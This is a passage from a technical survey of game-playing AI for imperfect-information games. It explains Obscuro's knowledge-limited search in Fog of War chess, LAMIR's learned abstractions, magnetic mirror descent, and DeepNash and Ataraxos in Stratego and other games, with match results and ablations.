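Information states this large almost never come up in real games, because players work hard to see what the opponent is doing. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had to consider an average of about 17,000 positions per move. A program can list that many, but the common-knowledge set also includes every position that the opponent might think the program considers possible, and so on.

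### Leaving out distant possibilities

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method, knowledge-limited subgame solving (KLSS), ignores most of the chain. Suppose Ann learns that the number is 2 or 3. If it is 3, Ben will think that it could be 4, so his best choice depends on how Ann would play if it were 4. That makes 4 matter to her even though she has ruled it out, and 1 matters for the same reason. KLSS keeps the numbers 1 to 4 and drops the rest. The search changes only Ann's policy for 2 and 3, and her policy for 1 and 4 stays as it was.

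This shortcut gives up the guarantee that makes re-solving safe. Suppose chance tells the first player, but not the second, a number from 1 to 100. They then play matching pennies, which the second player wins by matching. The first player's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.04 points per round. If the first player sees a 37 and searches with the policy for the other 99 numbers frozen, always choosing tails on 37 looks like an improvement, because it lowers the overall share of heads to 51.5%. The same reasoning applies to every number, so a player who searches each time will always choose tails and lose a full point per round to an opponent who also always chooses tails.

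Zhang and Sandholm proved that saving each solution in the blueprint and using it only in later games prevents this. In the example, the blueprint would be balanced after about four such changes, and later searches would find nothing to correct. But the method requires a blueprint for the whole game, which nobody has for Fog of War chess.

They also tested how often the problem arises in practice by computing deliberately weak blueprints for several small games and applying KLSS at every information state. With payoffs scaled from −1 to 1, exploitability fell from 0.181 to 0.125 in a version of Liar's Dice and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc poker. It fell in every game except a 100-number version of the chain game, where it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098. The method therefore seems safer in ordinary games than the theory guarantees, although the games tested are all tiny compared with Fog of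 War chess.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

The program that Zhang and Sandholm built on KLSS lost 9–1 in 2021 to Luis Chan, then the highest-rated player. It often gained an advantage early on and lost it by playing too pessimistically in the endgame. Obscuro, its successor, goes through these steps on every turn:

1. List every position consistent with what it has seen, usually less than a million.
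2. Take the positions from its previous search tree that are still possible. If there are fewer than 256, add random ones from the list.
3. Build a subgame from these positions and the ones a single step away from them in the chain of knowledge, and delete the rest of the old tree.
4. Solve the subgame with a form of CFR while adding new positions to the tree, until time runs out.
5. Pick a move from at most three candidates.

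Obscuro has no earlier analysis of the random positions it adds in step 2, so it assumes that the opponent would know where every piece is in those positions. In the positions it keeps from its previous search, it can still take into account what the opponent doesn't know, which lets it bluff. In one game, it captured a defended pawn with an unprotected bishop. The opponent could not see Obscuro's queen and could not safely recapture, because the queen might have been guarding the bishop.

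The subgame in step 3 differs from KLSS in one respect. In the number game, Obscuro would also let Ann change her policy for 1 and 4, as if the numbers from 1 to 4 were the entire common-knowledge set. Zhang and Sandholm call this knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving, or KLUSS. The search can also keep extending the tree in the situations it unfreezes, which helps it find bluffs that take many moves to work.

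As in other forms of re-solving, the opponent can leave the subgame and take a fixed payoff. If Obscuro's policy is already good enough that the opponent would never gain by staying, the program instead tries to maximize the opponent's smallest loss from staying.

The solver in step 4 is predictive CFR+, a version of CFR+ that also uses a prediction of the next iteration's regrets. Most CFR programs play their average policy, but Obscuro plays the latest one. Researchers conjecture that the latest policy also converges in predictive CFR+. Zhang and Sandholm measured its distance from an equilibrium of the search tree and found that it was typically about half a pawn.

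Obscuro solves its tree while expanding it, an idea that comes from growing-tree CFR, the search in Student of Games. Obscuro's version has a node for each position instead of each public state, and its search is one-sided. Both players explore during a simulation in Student of Games, whereas in Obscuro one player explores while the other follows its current CFR policy, and they swap roles after each expansion. This saves time because the program doesn't examine positions that neither player is trying to reach, which cannot affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm proved that with unlimited time, one-sided search on a whole game still finds an equilibrium.

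The exploring player spends half its simulations on random choices among the moves that its CFR policy currently plays. In the other half, it picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + σ(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

This is AlphaZero's PUCT rule with one change. Obscuro has no network to supply a prior for each move, so it uses σ, a measure of how much the move's value has varied during the search. The search therefore explores moves with uncertain values more often.

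The values come from Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine, which evaluates each new position as if both players could see the whole board. CFR normally starts by giving all moves equal probability, but in a position with one good move and thirty bad ones, that would make the position's estimated value drop sharply. Obscuro instead starts each new information state with the move Stockfish rates highest, and CFR adjusts the policy from there.

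When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the highest probability. It randomizes only if the opponent would gain nothing by staying in the subgame. Even then, it chooses among at most three moves, all of which must have kept a positive probability throughout the second half of the search.

Obscuro did no training on Fog of War chess. In its matches against people it ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. With five seconds per move, its search tree contained about a million positions on average and reached almost eleven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

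### Match results and ablations

| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

Zhang and Sandholm counted 100 games against rated players and excluded another 17, for example because the opponent disconnected or lost on purpose. The top-ranked player faced Obscuro in ten games on each of two days, and had the night in between to look for weaknesses.

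A score of 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. With only 20 games, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 490 points, but the two players were very unlikely to be equally strong. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. This pace probably favours a computer, but it was the most popular one on Chess.com at the time, and people rarely play slow games of this variant. The result is good evidence that Obscuro is stronger than any human at the speed people usually play.

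Zhang and Sandholm also played the full program against versions with one feature changed. The Elo figures below follow from the scores.

| Change to the opponent | Full program's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| A simple handmade evaluation replaces Stockfish | 81.9% | 262 |
| It randomizes without the usual restrictions | 70.2% | 149 |
| KLSS replaces KLUSS | 58.0% | 56 |
| Both players explore, as in Student of Games | 53.3% | 23 |

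Randomizing less helped more than KLUSS or one-sided search. Players have to randomize in this game, but a search that stops after a few seconds still gives some probability to bad moves, and limiting randomization removes most of them. The limits may also make the program more predictable. Zhang and Sandholm point out that a player who could predict every move of an opponent would in effect be playing ordinary chess against someone who cannot see the board. The other versions did not try to learn Obscuro's habits, so these matches do not measure that risk.

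The handmade evaluation considers only material and the number of squares each player can see. With it, Obscuro still scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish 13. Obscuro's better search therefore outweighed the 2021 program's far better evaluation in that match.

Obscuro also played better with more search time. It scored 56.4% against a copy of itself when it had 1/8 second per move and the copy had 1/16, and it still scored 52.3% when it had 16 seconds and the copy had 8.

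### What the results rest on

KLUSS has no safety guarantee, and safety is hard even to define for Obscuro. Re-solving guarantees that the new policy will be no more exploitable than the old one, but neither of Obscuro's policies covers the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm argue that KLUSS should usually help anyway, because the policy Obscuro carries over from its last move comes from a shallow search and leaves a lot to improve. This is plausible, but they report no estimate of how exploitable Obscuro is, and good match results can hide large weaknesses, as they did for the poker program Slumbot.

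*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, which Sandholm wrote with two researchers in Prague in 2026, gives some reason for caution about knowledge-limited search. Its method starts from a trained policy network and keeps training it during play, on hidden situations that another network generates. In the larger games, more computation improved the versions that considered the whole public state but seemed to make the knowledge-limited version worse. This finding may not apply to Obscuro, which uses CFR and improved with every doubling of time.

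Obscuro's evaluation also relies on the game's similarity to ordinary chess. ReBeL and Student of Games estimate values for public belief states, but Obscuro gives each position a single value regardless of the players' beliefs. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that this does little harm in Fog of War chess because the most important factor is material, which both players know. This approach would fail in poker, where a hand's value depends on the players' ranges. Obscuro also has to keep every possible position in memory, which is impossible in Stratego.

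The search is not specific to chess. When nothing is hidden, the common-knowledge set is a single position, KLSS is safe everywhere, and one-sided growing-tree CFR can run as it does in Fog of War chess. But Zhang and Sandholm tested the search only on Fog of War chess. A strong result in ordinary chess would be little evidence of the method's strength anyway, since Stockfish would supply the evaluations.

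A network that doesn't search may now have caught up with Obscuro. Fan and Farina (2026), in *Field-Time Transformers*, used self-play to train a network that tracks what a player has learned about each of the 64 squares over time. It scored 59.6%, a lead of about 68 Elo points, against their reimplementation of Obscuro's search. The reimplementation used a tree of one million positions, about the size that Obscuro reaches in five seconds, but it may be weaker than the original program.

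### LAMIR: searching a smaller, learned game

Obscuro shrinks the search by dropping situations. Another approach groups similar situations, as the early poker programs did with hands, but lets a network learn the groups. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) does this with an algorithm called LAMIR. Like MuZero, it learns its own model of the game and doesn't need the rules when it searches.

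LAMIR learns from complete records of simulated games. Its model has three main parts:

- For each public state, a network produces a fixed number L of abstract information states per player, and another assigns every real information state to one of them. Kubíček and Lisý used 20 in their largest games.
- A dynamics network takes one abstract state and one move for each player. It predicts the next abstract states, the reward and whether the game is over.
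- Another network predicts which moves are legal.

The algorithm needs some measure of similarity to form the groups. Kubíček and Lisý tried grouping information states by their legal moves, by the moves a trained policy would make there, and by the player's past moves.

During play, LAMIR uses the model to build a tree one turn deep and runs 1,000 iterations of CFR+ on it. At the end of the tree, each player picks one of ten variations of the trained policy for the rest of the game, much as players in Pluribus's search choose among four strategies. A value network estimates the result for each pair of choices. LAMIR then finds the abstract state that represents its real situation and plays the policy that CFR+ computed there. On the next turn it re-solves, using the abstract states from the previous tree.

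Most of the tests used Goofspiel, a bidding game in which each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N. Every round, both players secretly bid a card for a prize, and the higher bid wins it. In this version, players learn who won but never see each other's bids.

LAMIR was less exploitable than Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method that trains a policy without search, in both five-card Goofspiel and the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, provided that L was large enough. A public state in five-card Goofspiel contains at most 30 information states per player, while the largest in Oshi-Zumo contains 625. When the algorithm grouped information states by legal moves, five abstract states were enough to model Oshi-Zumo perfectly, so most of the differences between those 625 did not matter.

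With ten or more cards, the game is too big for exact exploitability calculations, so Kubíček and Lisý played LAMIR against RNaD. Both had trained on three million games. The table shows LAMIR's win rates:

| How LAMIR grouped information states | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By legal moves | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| By the trained policy's moves | 62% | 58% | 62% |

At some decisions in these games, more than 10^18 situations are consistent with what both players know, about as many as in Fog of War chess, but LAMIR could still search at every turn. An earlier method from the same group, which searched only when the subgame was small enough, won 52% in the 13-card game. The only opponent was the same kind of policy without search, so the results show that searching a learned abstraction helps, but not how LAMIR would do against a strong specialist program or a person.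 The best grouping varied from game to game without an obvious pattern.

Grouping can make a player in the abstract game forget something it once knew, because two information states in different groups can have successors that share a group. CFR's guarantee generally requires players to remember everything. Kubíček and Lisý note that the guarantee still holds for a class of games that includes Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, but not for dark chess, Battleship or Stratego, and they did not test LAMIR on those games.

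LAMIR also cannot model chance events such as card deals, so Kubíček and Lisý had to supply the deals from the rules when they tested it on Leduc poker. The computation needed for search rises quickly, because the number of positions at the end of the tree can grow with the square of both L and the number of moves. With 20 abstract states, 15 moves and ten policy variations per player, searching a single turn can produce up to 20² × 15² × 10², or nine million, end positions.

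A learned model can also help before play starts. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use one to generate imagined training games, so that the program needs fewer real ones. They argue that the model has to see both players' moves during training, because otherwise it cannot tell the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that sees both moves needs only nine examples to learn every outcome. When payoffs were doubled for any round in which someone played paper, a model that saw only one player's moves got worse as it trained. Across five small benchmark games, imagined play sped up learning considerably early in training. Holeček and Lisý intend the method for settings where real games are slow or expensive, and do not expect it to replace well-tuned self-play where games are easy to simulate.

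## Stabilized self-play and learned beliefs: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Obscuro and Student of Games both have to list the hidden possibilities, and Stratego has far too many to list. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, in one of more than 10^33 ways. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the two battle, which reveals both and usually removes the weaker one. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

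DeepNash (2022) and Ataraxos (2026) play Stratego with networks that choose a move based on one player's information state, without listing what the opponent might have. Both learned by self-play, and their designers had to deal with a problem that hidden information creates for it.

### Self-play can go in circles

A common way to learn from self-play is to raise the probability of moves that earn more than average and lower the rest. In matching pennies, this leads to the same kind of cycle as switching between fixed choices. If the first player, who wins when the coins match, leans slightly toward heads, the second learns to prefer tails. The first then learns to prefer tails too, the second moves back to heads, and the cycle continues.

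The loops also get wider, because each player is responding to a policy that the other is already changing. A standard update rule multiplies each move's probability by e^(ηq) and rescales, where q is the move's current value and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, a small imbalance takes about 63 updates to complete one loop and grows by about 37% in that time.

Regret matching also cycles, so most poker programs play the average of all their policies. Averaging is awkward with neural networks because the designers have to store all the old networks or train another one to imitate the mixture. Using the latest policy is much more convenient, if it is good enough.

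Regularization can stabilize self-play. The designers choose a reference policy, often one that gives every move the same probability, and penalize each player for deviating from it. In matching pennies, a penalty of strength 0.1 makes the players' strategies spiral inward, with each loop ending about 27% closer to the even mixture of heads and tails.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, turned this idea into an update called magnetic mirror descent. At each information state, the new policy is the π that maximizes

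Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here πₜ is the current policy, q(a) is the value of move a under the players' current policies, and ρ is the reference policy, or "magnet". KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The sum favours moves with high values, the term with α pulls the policy toward the magnet, and the term with η keeps each change small. The solution is

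πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a player has two moves with values 1 and 0, and the current policy and the magnet both give each move 50%. Let α be 0.1 and η be 1. The policy and magnet terms are the same for both moves, so they cancel. The ratio of the new probabilities is e^(1/1.1), or about 2.48, so the new policy plays the better move 71% of the time. Without the magnet, the ratio would be e and the policy would play that move 73% of the time.

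If the values stay the same, the next two updates raise the better move to 85% and 92%. The policy settles when the better move is e^(1/α) = e^10 times as likely as the worse one, which then has a probability of about 0.005%. With α = 1, it would settle at 73% and 27%. Strong regularization stabilizes learning but distorts the policy, so designers usually start with strong regularization and weaken it during training.

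The step size must also suit the regularization. In matching pennies with α = 0.1, the swings shrink only if η is below about 0.2, so the step size of 1 in the example above would make them grow despite the magnet.

Sokota and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the regularized game exponentially fast. The proof covers one-shot games such as rock-paper-scissors, and longer games if the program represents each policy as the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. It does not cover the version that matters most for neural networks, which applies the update separately at each information state using ordinary move values. That version converged in all four small games they tested, including Leduc poker and a variant of Liar's Dice.

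To approach a true Nash equilibrium, the program can weaken the regularization over time or let the magnet policy trail behind the current policy. Both variants did at least as well as CFR on the small games, though not as well as CFR+. Ordinary reinforcement-learning methods had not matched CFR in self-play before.

A later test by the same group suggests how much the magnet matters with neural networks. In their 2023 paper on update equivalence, Sokota and colleagues trained opponents to exploit several programs in 3 by 3 Dark Hex and in tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier to exploit, a policy that moves at random scored 74 in Dark Hex and 78 in tic-tac-toe. Self-play with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the most widely used policy-gradient method, scored 100 and 90 after ten million steps, which made it easier to exploit than random play.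 Magnetic mirror descent scored 20 and 15.

### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at a high level, used a closely related idea. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) introduced the program, which learns by Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method later used as an opponent for LAMIR.

This method penalizes a player for choosing a move more often than the reference policy does, and gives the player a bonus when the opponent does so. The players learn until their policies stop changing. Those policies then become the new references, and the process repeats.

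Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Both players' reference strategies start at 99.9% heads, and the penalty has a strength of 0.2. Learning converges to the first player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. A second round starting from those strategies gives about 47% and 39%, and later rounds approach 50% for both.

DeepNash did not search during play because Perolat and colleagues judged that existing search methods could not handle so many hidden arrangements of pieces. Its network took as input the player's own pieces, the known information about the opponent's pieces, and the last 40 moves. Because such a network always gives blunders some probability, the team trained it further to drop unlikely moves and filtered out obvious mistakes during play.

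In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform, and came third in the site's all-time ranking. Sokota and colleagues, whose Ataraxos paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, discount this result because most players had left Gravon by then, and its final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

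### Policy gradients in hidden-information games

DeepNash and magnetic mirror descent are policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to how well its moves turned out. For years many researchers believed that such methods needed extra techniques from game theory when information is hidden. Some trained each new policy against the average of the old ones (fictitious play). Others built up a set of opponents (double oracle) or used neural networks to estimate the regrets in CFR.

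*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 7,000 training runs in five large games, with new software to compute exact exploitability. The methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Unlike the PPO that scored terribly in the 2023 test, this study's PPO self-play had a penalty that pulled it toward a uniform policy.

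Hidden information still makes policy gradients noisier. After a game, the program has to estimate whether each move was better than average, but the result also depends on later moves, which are chosen partly at random. In chess this randomness fades as the policies become more definite. In a game like matching pennies, the second player should keep choosing at random, so the first player's move can appear to be worth +1 in one game and −1 in the next, although its true value is 0.

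Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, address this by averaging over the later moves a player could have made instead of using only the sampled one. A second network, which can see all the hidden information but only during training, supplies the value of each move. In three games with 23 to 52 million information states, their method had more than 15% lower exploitability than tuned versions of PPO, magnetic mirror descent and two other methods, while using about 5% more computation.

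Fan and Farina also trained a network for heads-up no-limit hold'em in 63 hours on four consumer graphics cards. It won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand against Slumbot over a million hands, without search or a hand-picked set of raise sizes. They say this isn't a decisive win. Still, Student of Games won only 7 mbb per hand against Slumbot with search and far more computation, though the two teams may have used different versions of Slumbot.

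Regularized self-play also struggles to explore in long games. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. They made Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel harder by requiring the player to walk across a grid to carry out each decision. A learner may then take a very long time to reach the important choices by chance. Starting some of the training games from recorded positions let the learner solve much larger versions with the same computation.

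Starting from recorded positions is risky when information is hidden. For example, if the poker positions come from someone who bluffs too often, the learner will call too often. Lanier and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the network an input that indicates whether each game had started normally. They also report that another group lowered exploitability in several games by using a running average of the network's past weights as the magnet instead of a uniform policy.

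### How Ataraxos learns Stratego

Ataraxos began as a project at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford. It uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. The set-up network places the 40 pieces one square at a time. The move network chooses a piece and its destination, and estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Both learn from the same self-play games, which start from the set-up network's arrangements.

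The training rule is PPO with two penalties, one for moving too far from the policy that played the games and one for moving too far from a reference policy called the magnet. The magnet for moves picks a movable piece at random, then picks one of that piece's moves. This keeps a Scout, which can move any number of squares in a line, from getting extra probability for having more moves.

Sokota and colleagues shrink both the magnet's pull and the size of the updates as training goes on. In iteration n, the pull on the move network is 0.05/n^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 after 1,000 iterations and ends near 0.002 after about 42,000. The learning rate, which scales each update, stays at its maximum for about 2,300 iterations and then falls to a twentieth of that by about iteration 35,000. The program therefore makes its largest updates early, while the strong magnet keeps learning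 stable, and smaller ones as the magnet weakens.

They compare the regularization to an energy reserve. Weakening it too slowly left the program's play underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but soon stopped randomizing, which left it unable to learn much more and often easy to exploit.

They also trained the move network only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from expectations. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, produced a stronger player.

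Ataraxos's main training run took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and covered 163 million games. Including the network that guesses hidden pieces, training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that this cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on what one of its developers remembered. Ataraxos's faster simulator, which runs entirely on graphics processors, explains some of the difference in cost, but not why Ataraxos needed so many fewer games.

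### One more update at the board

After the main training, the team trained a belief network on games the finished program played against itself. Given what one player knows, this network predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. It generates likely arrangements without listing all the possible ones.

On each turn, Ataraxos does the following:

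1. Sample possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network. With 25 legal moves, it samples about 40.
2. Try every legal move in every sample, for about 1,000 simulated games in total. After the first move, the move network plays both sides for another 39 moves.
3. Ask the move network for the value of each final position, and average these values for each legal move.
4. Apply one step of magnetic mirror descent to the network's move probabilities, using the averages as the move values, and choose a move at random from the result.

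The step is much larger than those in training. The penalty for leaving the network's policy is 0.02 and the pull toward the magnet is 0.002, so η is 50, α is 0.002, and αη is again 0.1. Suppose the network and the magnet both give two moves 50% each, and the simulations value one of them 0.02 higher on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning. The update then gives 71% and 29%, as in the earlier example. The program can take such a large step because it bases the values on 1,000 simulated games and changes the policy only for the current decision.

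The search samples hidden pieces, as determinization does, but it avoids strategy fusion because the move network in the simulated games receives only the information that the player to move would have.

The search also nearly preserves the network's mixture when all moves have equal value. In rock-paper-scissors with double scissors, every move is worth 0 against an equilibrium opponent. If the network already plays the equilibrium of 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors, this update changes the probabilities to 0.395, 0.395 and 0.21. The magnet shifts the mixture slightly toward uniform, but the program doesn't switch to always playing rock.

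### Why this search needs no public belief state

Ataraxos searches only at its actual information state, whereas ReBeL and Student of Games solve the rest of the game for all possible hands together. The stated justification is an idea called update equivalence.

One more iteration of self-play training would change the policy at every information state, but a player choosing a move needs the update only for the current state. That update depends on the players' current policies and the value of each move under them, which simulated games can estimate, and not on the updates at other states. A search is update-equivalent to a learning algorithm if, at any information state and for any current policy, it gives the same move probabilities as the algorithm's next iteration. A player who searches this way on every turn is in effect playing the next iteration's policy throughout the game.

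Sokota and colleagues proved that the search's result approaches the learning algorithm's update as the number of simulated games grows. The search can only be as good as that update, so it needs an algorithm whose latest policy improves. This rules out ordinary CFR, where only the average policy is guaranteed to get better.

For fully cooperative games, they proved that a small enough step of mirror descent, the same update without the magnet, never lowers the players' average score. They have no such proof for two-player zero-sum games like Stratego, and rely instead on experiments in which the latest policy of magnetic mirror descent converged. Student of Games has a bound on its exploitability, but it is too loose to be useful in large games.

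The experimental support comes mainly from small games. In 3 by 3 Dark Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, adding the search to a random policy cut its exploitability scores from 74 and 78 to 50, although the program considered only ten possible positions at a time.

### The matches in Stratego

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and ranked first in the world for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer and the program played 20 games online over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

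Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half, it scored 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If the games were independent, an equally strong player would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive ones less than once in 3,000 series. They were not really independent, because Niemeijer changed his play as he learned, but his learning should have helped him. The series was a fairer test than DeepNash's anonymous online games. The result is strong evidence that Ataraxos is better than the best human players.

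In August 2025, visitors to the Stratego World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2. This shows that the program can play well against many styles, but the visitors varied in strength and each had little time to study it.

The Ataraxos team offered to arrange a match against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Their championship records, 19–9 for DeepNash in 2023 and 38–2 for Ataraxos in 2025, allow only a rough comparison because the two programs faced different people.

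Sokota and colleagues also report no estimate of Ataraxos's exploitability. Calculating it exactly is infeasible in Stratego, but researchers can train a program to exploit a fixed opponent, as the same group did in its small games. Slumbot's hidden weaknesses in poker are a reason to run such a test on Ataraxos. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for flaws, but that is a weaker test. The team has released its Stratego code, so others can try training an exploiter.

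### How much the search adds

The team compared several versions of the search in games between programs. The margin of error is about 40 Elo points for most of the full-length searches.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| 200 simulated games, each ten moves long | 2,169 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| No pull toward the magnet | 2,174 |
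| No pull toward the move network | 1,733 |

Search adds about 123 points, so the full program should score about 67% against its own network playing without search. Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore comes from training. Libratus, in contrast, got most of its strength from search, and its stored strategy alone lost slightly to an older program.

The belief network accounts for about 70 of those points, fewer than one might expect, although the margins of error are wide. Without the pull toward the move network, search makes the program 362 points weaker than it is with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then learns to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

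They also found that the program got weaker when they removed from training the shrinking learning rate, the shrinking regularization or the filter that selects surprising moves. They did not retune the other settings after each removal, so these tests show how much each part matters in this design, not whether a different design could do without it.

### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The team then applied the same approach to three other games, training new networks for each.

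In Barrage Stratego, with eight pieces per side, Ataraxos played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the first three series used the move network alone.

| Opponent | Search | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | No | 29 | 4 | 17 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | No | 36 | 2 | 12 | 74% |
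| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | No | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Yes | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |

Together, the results leave little doubt that Ataraxos was the stronger player. Its lead was smaller than in full Stratego, partly because luck plays a larger role in the short game. Its score against Niemeijer was 12 percentage points higher with search, even though he had already played 50 games against the same set-ups. But with only 50 games in each series, luck could account for a difference of that size.

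Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The team builds five stacks of cards in order and scores up to 25 points. Ataraxos set a new record for each number of players. The table shows results over 10,000 games per setting:

| Players | Average score without search | Average score with everyone searching | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with everyone searching |
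|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Search is risky in a cooperative game because partners draw conclusions from each other's moves. If a player departs too far from the policy its partners expect, they will misread its hints. A small step away from that policy limits this danger. In their 2023 experiments, Sokota and colleagues found that results improved with larger steps up to a point and then got worse.

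Those experiments also compared the approach with searches based on public information, which had dominated Hanabi. In a standard two-player game, the update-equivalent search matched the best of them at 24.62 points while taking two seconds per decision instead of 180. In a version with seven cards per player, where there are too many possible hands to list, it scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for the best public-information search. This is the most direct evidence that avoiding public belief states helps as hidden information grows.

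In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, two "peasants" who cannot see each other's cards cooperate against a "landlord", and the first side to empty a hand wins. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points per game (standard error 0.015), with the programs swapping roles on the same deals. It beat an older program, DouZero, by 0.350. Without search, its network beat PerfectDou by 0.152 and DouZero by 0.286.

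Those last two figures are identical to those Fan and Farina report for their own dou dizhu network, so the two programs are apparently the same. Search added another 0.107 points in direct play. Against the plain network, it gained the peasants about 0.12 points and the landlord about 0.10, a difference smaller than the standard errors. These results give little support to Sokota and colleagues' suggestion that search helps the peasants coordinate.

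Neither Hanabi nor dou dizhu has the equilibrium guarantee of two-player zero-sum games, so the evidence consists of scores. In Hanabi, all the players were copies of the same program, so the scores do not show how well it would cooperate with people. All the reported dou dizhu matches were against other programs.

Ataraxos uses the same approach in all four games, but with different settings. The Barrage program has a fixed learning rate and searches ten moves ahead instead of 40. The Hanabi program uses a different type of neural network and plays its simulated games to the end. For Stratego, the team designed the network's input by hand. It records, for example, which pieces have threatened or fled from others and how each captured piece was lost. People adapt and retrain Ataraxos for each game, as they do with Student of Games.

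### With nothing hidden

All four games hide information, and nobody appears to have tested Ataraxos's approach on chess or Go, so what follows is an inference from how the search works.

In chess, the belief network would have nothing to predict, so every sample would be the actual board. The search would try each legal move, let the move network play out the next few dozen moves for both sides, average the final values and update the move probabilities once. This is close to Monte Carlo search, which plays the move with the best average. Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin pointed out in 1996 that Monte Carlo search performs one step of policy iteration, a learning algorithm that converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. So the idea behind Ataraxos's search still makes sense when nothing is hidden.

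The search would probably be much weaker than AlphaZero's, however, because it does not build a tree. In the earlier example, a move has ten replies, nine worth 0.8 to the player and one worth 0.1. If the move network gives the strong reply a probability of 5% and spreads the rest over the others, the simulated games will average about 0.77, however many the program runs, while AlphaZero's average would fall toward 0.1. Ataraxos could learn to expect the strong reply through further training, but it couldn't find that reply during the game.

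Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Stratego too. Their search imitates one training update, so extra computing time can make the values more accurate but cannot take the policy beyond that update.

Earlier research gives some idea of what is lost by searching without a tree. A 2023 paper reports that Thomas Anthony found such searches did surprisingly well compared with MCTS in Hex, and that Jessica Hamrick and colleagues found the two comparable in a variety of settings, except Go.

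The 2023 paper also describes ways to search more deeply. In one, the program updates its own later decisions as well as the current one. In another, it assumes that the opponent will make an update at the next move. MCTS also revises choices at future positions, so these variants are a step toward it. Both converged in tests on small hidden-information games, and the paper names algorithms resembling AlphaZero as a goal for future work. Ataraxos updates only the move it is about to make.

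## Playing new games from their rules alone

AlphaZero, Student of Games and Ataraxos each need a new training run for every game. In general game playing, an agent gets the rules of a new game and must play it with little time to prepare. Language models have made two new approaches possible. They can write a program that plays the game or choose the moves themselves.

### Rules and a clock

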